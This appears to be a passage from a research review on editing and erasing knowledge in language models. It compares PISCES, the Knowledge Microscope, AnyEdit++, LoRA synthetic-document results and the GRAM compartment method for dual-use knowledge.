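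Some results on removal favour the first explanation. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025) introduces PISCES, which splits MLP weights into learned features, edits those that encode a concept such as Harry Potter, and puts the weights back together. PISCES removed concepts more specifically and more robustly than earlier methods. In *The Knowledge Microscope*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) found that learned features worked better than neurons for erasing private information. Both results show that the basis affects how well removal works, but a better basis can help without making the whole change small.

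Other results point towards the second explanation. Shone and Dunlap found facts spread over many readable neurons, and most of the mismatch that Verma and colleagues found remained even at the best layer for each fact. Still, the English and Hindi corrections may share a component. They were about 76 degrees apart on average, whereas unrelated directions in a space of thousands of dimensions would be almost exactly 90 degrees apart.

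An edit too large to store as one association may still be split into smaller ones. *AnyEdit++* (Tian, He and colleagues, 2026) edits long passages such as proofs and programs, which a single vector often can't make a model reproduce. It cuts the passage at the tokens to which the model assigns the lowest probability, fits a separate key and correction for each segment, and writes them all into the weights with one least-squares update. Cutting there makes the keys less alike than cutting at regular intervals does, so the segments interfere less. The method teaches a model one long text, but it doesn't ensure that the model applies what the text implies.

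The synthetic-document results fit neither explanation neatly. LoRA made only a low-rank update to each matrix, yet the changes spread to distant consequences, so a change can be low-rank without being confined to one layer or one association. Repeating the experiment at lower ranks and in fewer layers would show how small the update can be and still spread this way.

Developers could also make knowledge compact during training. Anthropic and AE Studio have tried this with a method called GRAM, which adds a removable compartment to the model for each category of dual-use knowledge (knowledge with both beneficial and harmful uses). Training on text in one of those categories updates only the matching compartment. The results are preliminary, and Anthropic hasn't used the method in its production models.
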